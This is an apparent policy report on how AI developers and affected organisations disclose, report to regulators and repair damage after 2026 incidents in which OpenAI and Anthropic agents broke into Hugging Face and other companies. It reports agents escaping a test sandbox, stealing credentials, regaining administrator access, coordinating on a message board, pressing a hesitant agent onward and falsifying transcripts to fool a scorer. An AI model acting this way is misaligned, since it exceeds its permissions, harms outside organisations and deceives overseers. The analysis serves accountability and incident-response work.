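| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in; the model was unknown and the check of customer data unfinished |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model", both from OpenAI |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | A detailed timeline, including five customer datasets |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The "pre-release" model was a research prototype; the models had also used four accounts on other services |
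| 30 July | Hugging Face | Corrections about third parties and the contents of the datasets |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat conference | The story began in May, and the agents had a message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues | A full chronology; about 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack |

On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had still not attributed the attack and that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. Hugging Face had suggested that an unrestricted open-weight model might be responsible. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the attack could have been used to argue for banning models that had nothing to do with it.

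OpenAI went public quickly, the day after it matched the two investigations. But its statement did not include the dates of the intrusion or the number of agents. Later that week, Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* dated the break-in to the previous weekend, a week after it happened, and attributed it to "one of OpenAI's models".

The phrase "pre-release model" was also misleading, because most readers would take it to mean a product about to go on sale. On 28 July OpenAI explained that the prototype was never meant for release, and that no models planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The second statement was true, but it covered only the Hugging Face attack. In August OpenAI disclosed that a different internal model, the one that regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, came from the same family as its next model, Astra.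 OpenAI may not have known this by 28 July, but anyone who read that day's update would have thought the next product had no connection with the affair.

The July update also mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations". This was an early sign of the wider problem that led to OpenAI's notices in September.

OpenAI was slower with the details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report but given no timetable, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) also reported calls for more transparency. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’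 in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Hugging Face published its detailed timeline 11 days after its first notice, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Forlini gives a date two days later. OpenAI published its full report 36 days after its first statement. The wait was reasonable because OpenAI had far more records to read, but it could have announced a target date in July.

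OpenAI gave the next part of its account in a talk added late to the Black Hat programme. The video came out a day later, and Willison had to build a timeline from it. He was unsure at first whether the earliest events took place in training or in testing, though it turned out to be training. Developers can sensibly discuss an attack at a security conference, but they should also publish any new facts in writing the same day, because affected organisations need text they can search and check against their logs.

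The August reports also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test and were investigating the scorer. In July, OpenAI had written that "all evidence suggests" the models were focused on finding a solution to the test. OpenAI added in August that its scorer never ran the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the effort did not improve their scores.

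### Who should speak first

The timings in this table are suggestions for an incident with one developer. If several developers share a fault, their common date applies instead.

| Step | When | Choice to make |
|---|---|---|
| First public notice | Within three days of the developer's private warning | Whether the affected organisation speaks first, and whether to name it |
| Developer's first statement | The same day, or within a day of the match if the affected organisation has already gone public | Joint or separate |
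| Updates | On dates announced in advance | What is firm enough to publish |
| Corrections | Within a day of confirming the error | How to mark the old wording |
| Full report | About six weeks after the first statement | How much technical detail and how many transcripts to include |

The affected organisation should have the first chance to speak, because its customers know it and it can tell them what to do. After three days, the developer should publish anyway, leaving out the name if the organisation wants that or can't be reached, as Anthropic did in July.

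The affected organisation should be able to veto publication of its own name, any quotation from its staff, and descriptions of its data and internal systems. It should also be able to hold back details of a weakness for as long as it reasonably needs to fix the problem. It should not be able to veto publication of the developer's name, the dates, a general account of what the model did, the number of organisations affected or the developer's own mistakes. It also should not be able to block a warning to people at risk, such as customers whose passwords the model took.

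The developer should have no veto over what the affected organisation publishes, but it can reasonably ask to see a draft a few hours beforehand to point out errors.

The developer and the organisation it attacked should usually publish separate statements. OpenAI's first statement quoted Delangue speaking warmly about collaboration. A day later Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reported that Delangue saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, and three days after that he publicly asked for the details. He may have been sincere each time, but a friendly quotation from the victim makes the matter look settled before the victim has seen the evidence. Heather Ceylan, the chief information security officer at Box, told her LinkedIn followers that the spin was "a little too clean" and made both companies look great.

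The two companies can still compare facts before publishing and link to each other's statements. A joint timeline is useful once they have matched their records. Developers that share a faulty supplier can publish together more easily, because none of them has attacked another.

### Four tests of the wording

A first statement should make clear who did what to whom. It should also separate what is known from what is not, avoid blaming the victim and leave out product promotion. OpenAI's statement of 21 July, Anthropic's of 30 July and Hugging Face's of 16 July each fall short on at least one of these points.

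OpenAI's headline, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", did not disclose that one company's models had attacked the other. OpenAI admitted its models' role in the second sentence of the text, but Straight Arrow opened its article by reporting that the two had announced "a new partnership". Axios stated the cause plainly in eleven words: "OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models". Anthropic's headline, about "investigating" incidents, was also vague, but its opening sentence stated that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Hugging Face was as clear as it could be, given that it had not identified the attacker.

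A public account of who did what should cover the people involved as well as the model. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected to the idea of a model "going rogue" because it shifts the blame from the experimenters to the model. OpenAI disclosed that it had reduced the safeguards, but called the test environment "highly isolated". In a heading in its August report, it still described the environment as "secure", although the agents had repeatedly escaped from it. Anthropic did better by listing checks that it and its contractor could have made, and by promising to approach the repairs as though it alone were responsible.

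Hugging Face was the most careful about uncertainty. It said it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data and did not know which model was involved. But its phrase "several credentials" was an understatement. Dubach notes that its later timeline included a single secret object containing 136 keys. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, then weakened that caveat by writing "all evidence suggests". Anthropic warned against reading too much into a comparison of three models, but stated as fact that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It revised that explanation in September.

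OpenAI avoided blaming Hugging Face and described weaknesses in both companies' systems. Anthropic was less careful, writing that Claude had exploited weak passwords and unprotected entry points, and that a security company's scanner had apparently treated new packages as safe. These details show how little skill the attacks required, but they would have been better left to the full report because the organisations were anonymous and could hardly defend themselves in public.

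The worst problem with OpenAI's statement was that it promoted the company's models. It mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of model performance and encouraged other defenders to apply for access. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Hugging Face also praised its own AI-assisted detection, but it gave defenders practical advice about keeping a model ready for emergencies.

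It is better for a developer to leave comparisons with competitors to independent analysts, or at least to a later report. Anthropic ended its statement by listing four ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. One was that its models had used an open connection rather than an unknown flaw. That was true, but leaving a connection open is the more basic mistake. Another was that its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real, though it had already broken in by then.

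Of the three first statements, only Hugging Face's contained an apology, and Hugging Face was the victim.

### Correcting the record

Hugging Face changed its timeline several times. According to Dubach, it clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and that the agents spent about two and a half of those inside its systems. This affects which logs an investigator has to search. Hugging Face also withdrew its claim that the five customer datasets were answer keys to the hacking test, and now says only that their names and files suggested a connection. That correction affects what people believe the agents were after.

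Dubach argues that corrections like these are not a failure of public reporting, as long as companies date them and make them openly. That seems right, because a company that fears looking inconsistent will either delay its first statement or leave errors in place.

A good correction appears at the top of the original page with the date, the old wording, the new wording and the reason. OpenAI put its July updates at the top, but left "pre-release model" unmarked in the text below. Anthropic's July page has one marked correction, from 3 August, about the name of the test OpenAI had been running. It has no note about the revised explanation of Claude's behaviour or the deleted records that Anthropic disclosed in September. Someone who finds the July page through a search would have to follow a "related content" link to learn that the account had changed.

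### Naming victims and bystanders

Removing a name does not always make an organisation anonymous. Anthropic's descriptions alone might let competitors or former employees recognise the security company that ran Claude's package or the company that had the same name as the fictional target. The developer should therefore show the organisation the whole description and let it ask for vaguer wording.

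A name can also lead readers to blame the wrong people. The agents used an application at Modal as a base, and whoever set it up had labelled it CyberGym, the name of a public hacking benchmark. The benchmark's creators had not deployed the application, which had an entry point that their software does not provide. Hugging Face explained this in its corrections of 30 July and also cleared the maintainers of ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running. OpenAI still wrote of a "CyberGym application" in August, which could revive the confusion. It would have been fairer to write "an application that its operator had labelled CyberGym".

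Individual account holders should remain anonymous unless they choose otherwise. Someone whose leaked password was used by an AI agent to attack a company has done nothing newsworthy, and a published name would stay searchable for years.

### Technical detail

Hugging Face closed the entry route before outlining it in its first notice. This was safe because Hugging Face runs its own service, so one repair protected all its users. Publishing a similar outline for software that customers install themselves, such as Artifactory, could expose everyone who has not yet updated.

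The developer should publish the type of weakness, the affected versions and the signs of intrusion as soon as a fix or workaround exists. It can withhold working attack code until most customers have had time to update, and may not need to publish it at all. Attackers gain most from the exact commands, while defenders can often find an intruder with a list of file names and addresses. Security teams also learn from code, however, and Forlini noted that Hugging Face's account contained some while OpenAI's report contained none.

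OpenAI's omission of the prompt is harder to justify on security grounds. The prompt would help outsiders judge how OpenAI ran the test and would be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI could have removed anything sensitive and marked the gap.

### Publishing transcripts

Short extracts from a model's reasoning make a report vivid but can easily mislead. In one extract that OpenAI published, an agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." The agent only paused, and another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Without that context, the quote looks like a refusal. OpenAI included the context and used the episode to show how agents could draw one another into misconduct.

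A complete transcript is better evidence than selected quotations, so Anthropic was right to promise one. Before releasing a transcript, the developer should remove credentials, personal data and working exploits for unpatched systems. It should then let the affected organisation check the redacted transcript, since a harmless-looking file path may identify the organisation.

If a full transcript is too dangerous to publish, the developer should mark every change in the extracts it publishes. Wijk and colleagues put curly brackets around paraphrased reasoning and angle brackets around parts whose meaning they were unsure of. The brackets are slightly awkward to read, but they prevent anyone from quoting the investigators' words as the agent's.

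### When "no evidence" is premature

"We have found no evidence of further harm" can mean that investigators checked everything, that they have barely started, or that the records which would show the harm no longer exist.

On 16 July Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later said an agent had repurposed a public dataset repository to store private data it had taken. The two accounts may be compatible, because agents also created their own repositories. To tell whether they are, a reader would need to know what Hugging Face had checked and whose repository the agent had used.

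Small qualifications matter too. By Dubach's account, Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had shipped to users. The word "shipped" was necessary because, according to OpenAI's report, agents had altered a private code repository and opened a draft change that was never released. A journalist who shortened the finding to "no unauthorised changes" would have been wrong.

OpenAI was more careful on 28 July, when it wrote that its review "to date" had found nothing else as severe or as large in scale, but it didn't say how much of the review remained. Anthropic gave the number of runs it had searched, so readers could see what its claim covered, although it later found that it had missed some. A developer should give the public the same account of what it has searched as it gives in a private notice, with a date for finishing the rest. If logs are missing, it should say that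 it can't tell whether there were other incidents.

### A first statement for an invented incident

Suppose a developer called Larkfield AI discovers on 5 March that its test model, Corvid, has broken into a payroll company. The company asks Larkfield not to name it, but approves a short description of its business and starts writing to its customers. Larkfield publishes this on 7 March:

> **A Larkfield AI model broke into another company's systems**
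>
> Between 01:10 and 04:45 UTC on 3 March, our test model Corvid broke into the systems of a payroll software company, which had not agreed to take part in the test. It copied about 400 customer records and two passwords. We had left open an internet connection that should have been closed. We are sorry. We found the break-in on 5 March, stopped all hacking tests and told the company that day. It has replaced the passwords and is contacting the customers affected. We do not yet know whether Corvid reached anyone else. We have checked 2,100 of 9,000 test runs and found no other case so far. We will report again by 13 March. The network addresses Corvid used and a 24-hour contact are below.

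## Reporting to regulators and the police

Publishing a statement doesn't satisfy a legal duty to report an incident to a government. Several recent laws impose such a duty on AI developers, and older laws impose one on any organisation that lets an intruder reach personal data. The two groups differ in their definitions and deadlines, and lawyers disagree about whether the newer laws covered even the Hugging Face break-in.

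### Who owes a report

The originating developer may have to report what its model did. The affected organisation may have to report what happened to its data, even if it did nothing wrong, because breach-notification duties usually depend on what the intruder accessed. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies may have to give further notices under the rules for their own sectors.

A developer's report to California about its model does not replace a report to a data-protection authority about the data of the affected organisation's customers, or vice versa. The organisation may need the developer's records to complete its own notice, because it can't describe the data properly until it knows what the model copied.

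A developer can also owe both kinds of report. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from OpenAI's own users to image-hosting sites. For those images, OpenAI was in much the same position as a breached company, and it may have owed breach notices itself.

### Three state laws with one definition

In July 2025 only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them that September by enacting SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model" using more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not it has released the model.

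California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. CalMatters (2025) reported that a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation of its published safety framework.

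New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CIO Dive. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that a New York developer must report when it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California's duty applies only once one definitely has. New York's attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens can't sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

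Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so an event that falls outside California's definition also falls outside Illinois's. Developers should still check Illinois's deadline and starting date separately.

A California report can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal that the public and developers can both use, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself.

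These reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first official summary, due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymous, combined information. The public therefore has no way to check whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to California.

### The four categories

Arnold and Llerena argued in July that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the break-in under any of the three state laws. This table applies SB 53's four categories to the case.

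| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A suitable type of event, but far too little damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury |
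| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The second category depends on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. The Hugging Face attack was arguably both. But the definition only covers a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

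That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena split into three elements. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information, but they also saw a more innocent reading, in which the agents had simply used every available means to solve the task. Public information at that stage did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

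They considered the second element arguably met because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking but had not planned for deception or an attack on a real company. The third element, increased catastrophic risk, seemed the hardest to satisfy because nobody had been hurt, the financial harm was limited, and most improvements in a model's abilities make its actions potentially more consequential to some extent.

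Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that a developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophe has become more likely before it knows whether to report, although reports are meant to help the government answer those questions.

### What the August reports changed

Arnold and Llerena did not have the detailed reports that came out on 26 August. Those reports considerably strengthen the case for deception, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified dozens of transcripts to fool the automatic scorer.

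Arnold and Llerena assumed that the agents broke into Hugging Face for the test answers, but the agents were mainly interested in the scorer. This correction supports the same conclusion, because stealing the answers would have been cheating, while faking a record for the developer's scorer comes much closer to what the statute describes.

OpenAI could reply that a scorer grades work and is not part of its "controls or monitoring". It also says that none of the falsification attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors check. But the statute refers to a model that uses deception "to subvert" controls, so the purpose of the deception seems to matter more than whether it succeeded. A court could reasonably decide either way.

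The second element also looks stronger. OpenAI had told each agent to use one specified flaw, so it clearly had not designed the test to elicit falsified records. The first unauthorised internet access, in May, happened outside the hacking evaluation.

On the third element, the August reports revealed how many agents had coordinated the attack, which makes a large, unsupervised cyberattack easier to imagine than it was in July. But the Hugging Face attack caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, and OpenAI's lawyers could fairly argue that the increase in *catastrophic* risk was small.

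The August evidence probably satisfies the first two elements and leaves the third open. A report was more likely to be compulsory than Arnold and Llerena could have known, but this still depends on an untested phrase. The deadline is also uncertain, because OpenAI might argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when it discovered the deception, possibly weeks after 20 July.

### What the definition misses

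The other 2026 cases are harder to fit into the state laws' definition of a reportable incident, even though several organisations had intruders in their systems. The fake profiles that an Anthropic model used in AISI's test were deceptive, but SB 53 counts only deception against the model's own developer. In Irregular's tests, the internet connection was already open, so the models did not need to deceive anyone.

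*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents. It finds that both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require harm to have occurred before an incident must be reported. This works badly when the harm happens on somebody else's systems, where the developer can't see it. The paper also notes that SB 53 doesn't provide for combining related incidents, whereas EU rules require financial companies to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. A similar rule would suit incidents caused by a fault at a shared testing contractor.

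Gomez and colleagues propose that a few kinds of event, including loss of developer control, should trigger escalation even if no one has confirmed harm. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox. Unauthorised entry into an outside organisation's systems would be a good addition to their list, because the developer can usually confirm it from a transcript without deciding what the model intended.

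SB 53 has a second route by which the state could learn of a case like Hugging Face's. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The developer's safety framework must also cover models that get round oversight. But because the summaries cover only the assessments a developer makes, one that makes few can report little. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments can encourage companies to skip them unless the law also sets minimum requirements.

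### The European Union's duty

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the rule that these providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties. The Commission has published a template for the reports and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

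The act's definition of a serious incident, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, covers four kinds of outcome:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A break-in that the victim repairs within days does not obviously belong on this list. The best argument for including one may be that EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so an attack that exposed customer records could count.

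The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. It is a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Its deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Outcome | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
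| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The second row fits the Hugging Face case far better than anything in the act's own definition.

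OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that it had filed no formal report on two other cases. In the first, its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. In the second, independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

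Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly. That seems right, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, because the act doesn't specify clearly how severe an incident has to be to be reportable. Unwanted edits all over a website are a nuisance to its owner but probably not "serious harm to property". An attempted attack on a registry that many programmers rely on is harder to dismiss, if it happened as the researchers described.

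### Does the EU duty cover a model in testing?

A more basic dispute is whether the act applies to laboratory tests at all. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports an objection from lawyers that this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. Bas Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, raised a similar doubt about whether OpenAI had to file its report on Hugging Face.

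The Commission takes a wider view of the AI Act. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the act may cover models that a company never releases. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, and described the act as product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market".

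*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Only about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. If all of them had run on the unreleased prototype, OpenAI would have had a much stronger claim to be exempt from reporting.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". It is unclear whether OpenAI's test counts, because the model reached Hugging Face's real servers, but the phrase usually describes a planned trial and OpenAI had planned a sealed test. Applying the exemption would give a developer less to report because its model had escaped by accident, which would be an odd result.

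The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, because the models developers test before release are the ones they understand least and run with the fewest safeguards. It is less certain that a court would accept it. Until a court decides, a developer should file the report, since doing so takes a few hours and concedes nothing.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The reporting duty already existed in July, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

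By October the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and issued requests for more.

In November the Commission asked the companies for more information. According to a spokesperson's summary relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), its questions included how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. The Commission would hardly have needed to ask how many incidents had happened if companies had been reporting every one.

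### The 72-hour rule for personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, sets the affected organisation's main European deadline. An organisation that controls personal data must notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It can send an incomplete notice and add details later. If the risk to individuals is high, the organisation must tell them too.

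The GDPR can apply to a breach by an AI agent, even though it was written long before such agents existed, because its rules depend on what happened to personal data. It doesn't require anyone to work out whether the model was deceptive. In September, Spain's data-protection agency was investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*).

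The organisation still has this duty if it learns that the attack came from a known developer's model, but the notice may change. The organisation can name the company that holds the copies and say whether that company has sealed them. The risk to the people concerned may be lower, since an AI company is less likely than a criminal to sell their details, but the organisation shouldn't assume this if the agents left copies in public places, as OpenAI's did.

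### Reports to the police

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement, although it did not yet know whose model was responsible. Reporting it that early was sensible because the intruder might have been a criminal group preparing to return, and because police can often compel other companies to hand over records that the victim can only request.

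Once the affected organisation learns that the attacker was a developer's model, it should tell the police the same day and give them the developer's contact details. The police then don't have to find the intruder. They can require the developer to keep its transcripts and the model, then find out whether anyone at the company knew what was happening. Legal liability is a separate matter that is already before a court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes the civil suit.

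Many US states allow the police to ask an organisation to delay telling customers about a breach. A common reason is to avoid alerting a suspect, but a delay does little to help with that when the suspect is an AI developer that has already announced the attack on its website.

The victim should not withdraw its report just because the developer has apologised. Some of the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found were already public, so the police report should stay open until somebody has ruled out a second intruder. The developer should contact the same investigators itself and never ask the victim to drop the matter.

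When the developer discovers the intrusion first, as Anthropic did, it should normally let the victim decide whether to involve the police, but it should not wait if somebody could get hurt. California's 24-hour rule is of limited help here because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model had switched off hospital equipment but not yet injured anyone, the incident might not qualify. The developer should call the hospital and the emergency services immediately, whatever the statute requires.

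A national cyber security agency is worth telling as well, since it can warn other organisations that the police have no reason to contact.

### The deadlines applied to July 2026

This table gives the deadlines as if each duty applied, which is doubtful in several cases. It counts OpenAI's deadlines from 20 July, when OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible, and Hugging Face's from 13 July, when the intrusion ended.

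| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Date in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Affected organisation | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach of personal data | 16 July |
| California, imminent danger to life | Developer | 24 hours after discovery | 21 July; no sign that this applied |
| New York | Developer | 72 hours after learning of the incident or reasonably believing it occurred | 23 July; law not yet in force |
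| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | Developer | 5 days after becoming aware of its model's involvement | 25 July |
| California, other critical safety incidents | Developer | 15 days after discovery | 4 August |
| EU AI Act | Developer | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |

Hugging Face was still checking on 16 July whether the intruder had reached customer data, so its 72-hour reporting period may have started later. "Probably responsible" sounds like a reasonable belief, which would start New York's reporting period on 20 July. California's wording is different, and a cautious lawyer there might wait until the company was certain.

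OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any deadline likely to apply to it. Euractiv confirms that the company reported to the AI Office but does not date the report, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day limit. If the incident counted as resolved on 29 July, when staff shut down the last known checkpoint, the final report to the AI Office was due by 27 September.

Deadlines would have made more difference in the Australian case. A 15-day deadline from OpenAI's discovery would have expired around the start of September, more than a week before OpenAI told any of the agencies. But a report to California would not have reached the Australian government, because SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the organisation its model attacked.

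### What the pending federal bills would change

The United States has no federal law that requires a developer to report this kind of incident as such. Three main proposals on frontier AI were before members of Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, and none had become law. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. (The last has no connection with the Shared AI Findings Exchange.)

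Each bill would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Each would also leave stronger state laws in place, so developers would probably still have to keep track of the deadlines in California and New York. The SAFE AI Act would also station government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at OpenAI might have heard about the 27 June alert from the people handling it, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, even if the company had filed no report. But most of that bill's measures would not start for 18 months. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

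SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then follow that rule instead. This would spare companies from filing similar reports with several governments, and a federal agency is better placed to act on a threat to national security. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models.

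Arnold and Llerena want reports to cover unreleased models and include much more information than California requires, whichever government receives them. The developer would have to say how long it took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, how quickly it alerted those affected and whether any of the harm is continuing. They suggest that a developer could send a simple notice first and the full answers after the event is over, to avoid distracting the people containing the attack.

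## Repairing the damage and deciding who pays

Even if a developer meets every reporting deadline, its victim may still have to replace stolen passwords, rebuild servers and pay a large bill. Repair means ending the model's access, restoring what it changed and compensating the victim for its losses. The victim has to do most of the technical work because it controls the systems, but the developer knows what its model did and often has far more money.

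### What the developer owes for each task

| Task | Who can do it | What the originating developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| End the intruder's access | The affected organisation; outside services, for accounts the model used there | A list of everything the model touched, and help with credential rotation |
| Restore what the model changed | The affected organisation, from backups or clean installations; website hosts and registries, for files on their services | A list of files and accounts the model left behind, removal of those within the developer's reach, copies of lost records, and engineers' time |
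| Make good the loss | The developer, its contractor or their insurers | Money |

The list of everything the model touched has to cover what it added as well as what it read. For Hugging Face, the list would include the 41 servers, the four code repositories, and credentials for the company's private network, cloud services and messaging platform. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also started programs in two connected groups of machines and joined an outside machine to the private network. Each item needs its own repair because, for example, replacing the network password may not disconnect a machine that has already joined.

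Copies of stolen data can also remain outside the victim's systems. OpenAI said its models had used public code-pasting and screenshot sites without breaking into any of them. Agents returned some of their results through such sites, so some copies could still be there after Hugging Face has cleaned all its servers.

A repair can fail if it misses a single means of access. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access at OpenAI using material that included a signing key, which could issue new administrator passes at any time. Deleting the accounts they had created would have achieved little while that key still worked.

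Credential rotation takes time because engineers have to find every program that relies on an old key before they switch it off. The developer can search its transcripts for each stolen credential and tell the victim which ones the agents used, so that the victim's staff can replace those first. It should also assign engineers to answer questions until the repairs are finished.

### How Hugging Face recovered

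Hugging Face did much of the repair work before it knew whose model had attacked it. By 16 July it had closed the way in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution, tightened the rules on what could run on its clusters, and changed its alerts so that a serious one would page somebody within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens too, which left them a little of the work.

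The scale of the rebuilding is less certain. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, and attributes the figure to a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Cloud Security Alliance's own summary of its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes mass credential rotation but does not include that figure. Hugging Face's first notice mentions rebuilding only "the compromised nodes".

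The figure is still plausible because Hugging Face contributed to the post-mortem. Staff who had lived through the incident also reviewed it, according to one of its authors on a page of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. It isn't clear whether "a third" refers to machines, clusters or computing power.

Hugging Face also had good reason to rebuild more than the agents were known to have damaged. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across its systems, and staff struggled to tell this code from real rootkits (tools that hide an intruder's presence). When in doubt, staff rebuilt the system. According to the post-mortem, this is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that an AI agent may have partly hallucinated.

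A developer should pay for the affected organisation's reasonable precautions, even if an investigation later finds that some of the rebuilt machines had not been compromised. The developer can reduce that bill by sharing the model's transcripts early, because they may show which leftover files were harmless.

### Is access to OpenAI's models a remedy?

By the time OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, Hugging Face had completed much of its analysis and repair. Access to a product also doesn't cover repair costs such as replacement servers and engineers' overtime.

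Access to the developer's product also costs the developer relatively little and may turn the victim into a customer. If the victim were given the same value in cash and would not spend it on the product, the access is a gift that may be useful, and the developer should not deduct it from what it owes.

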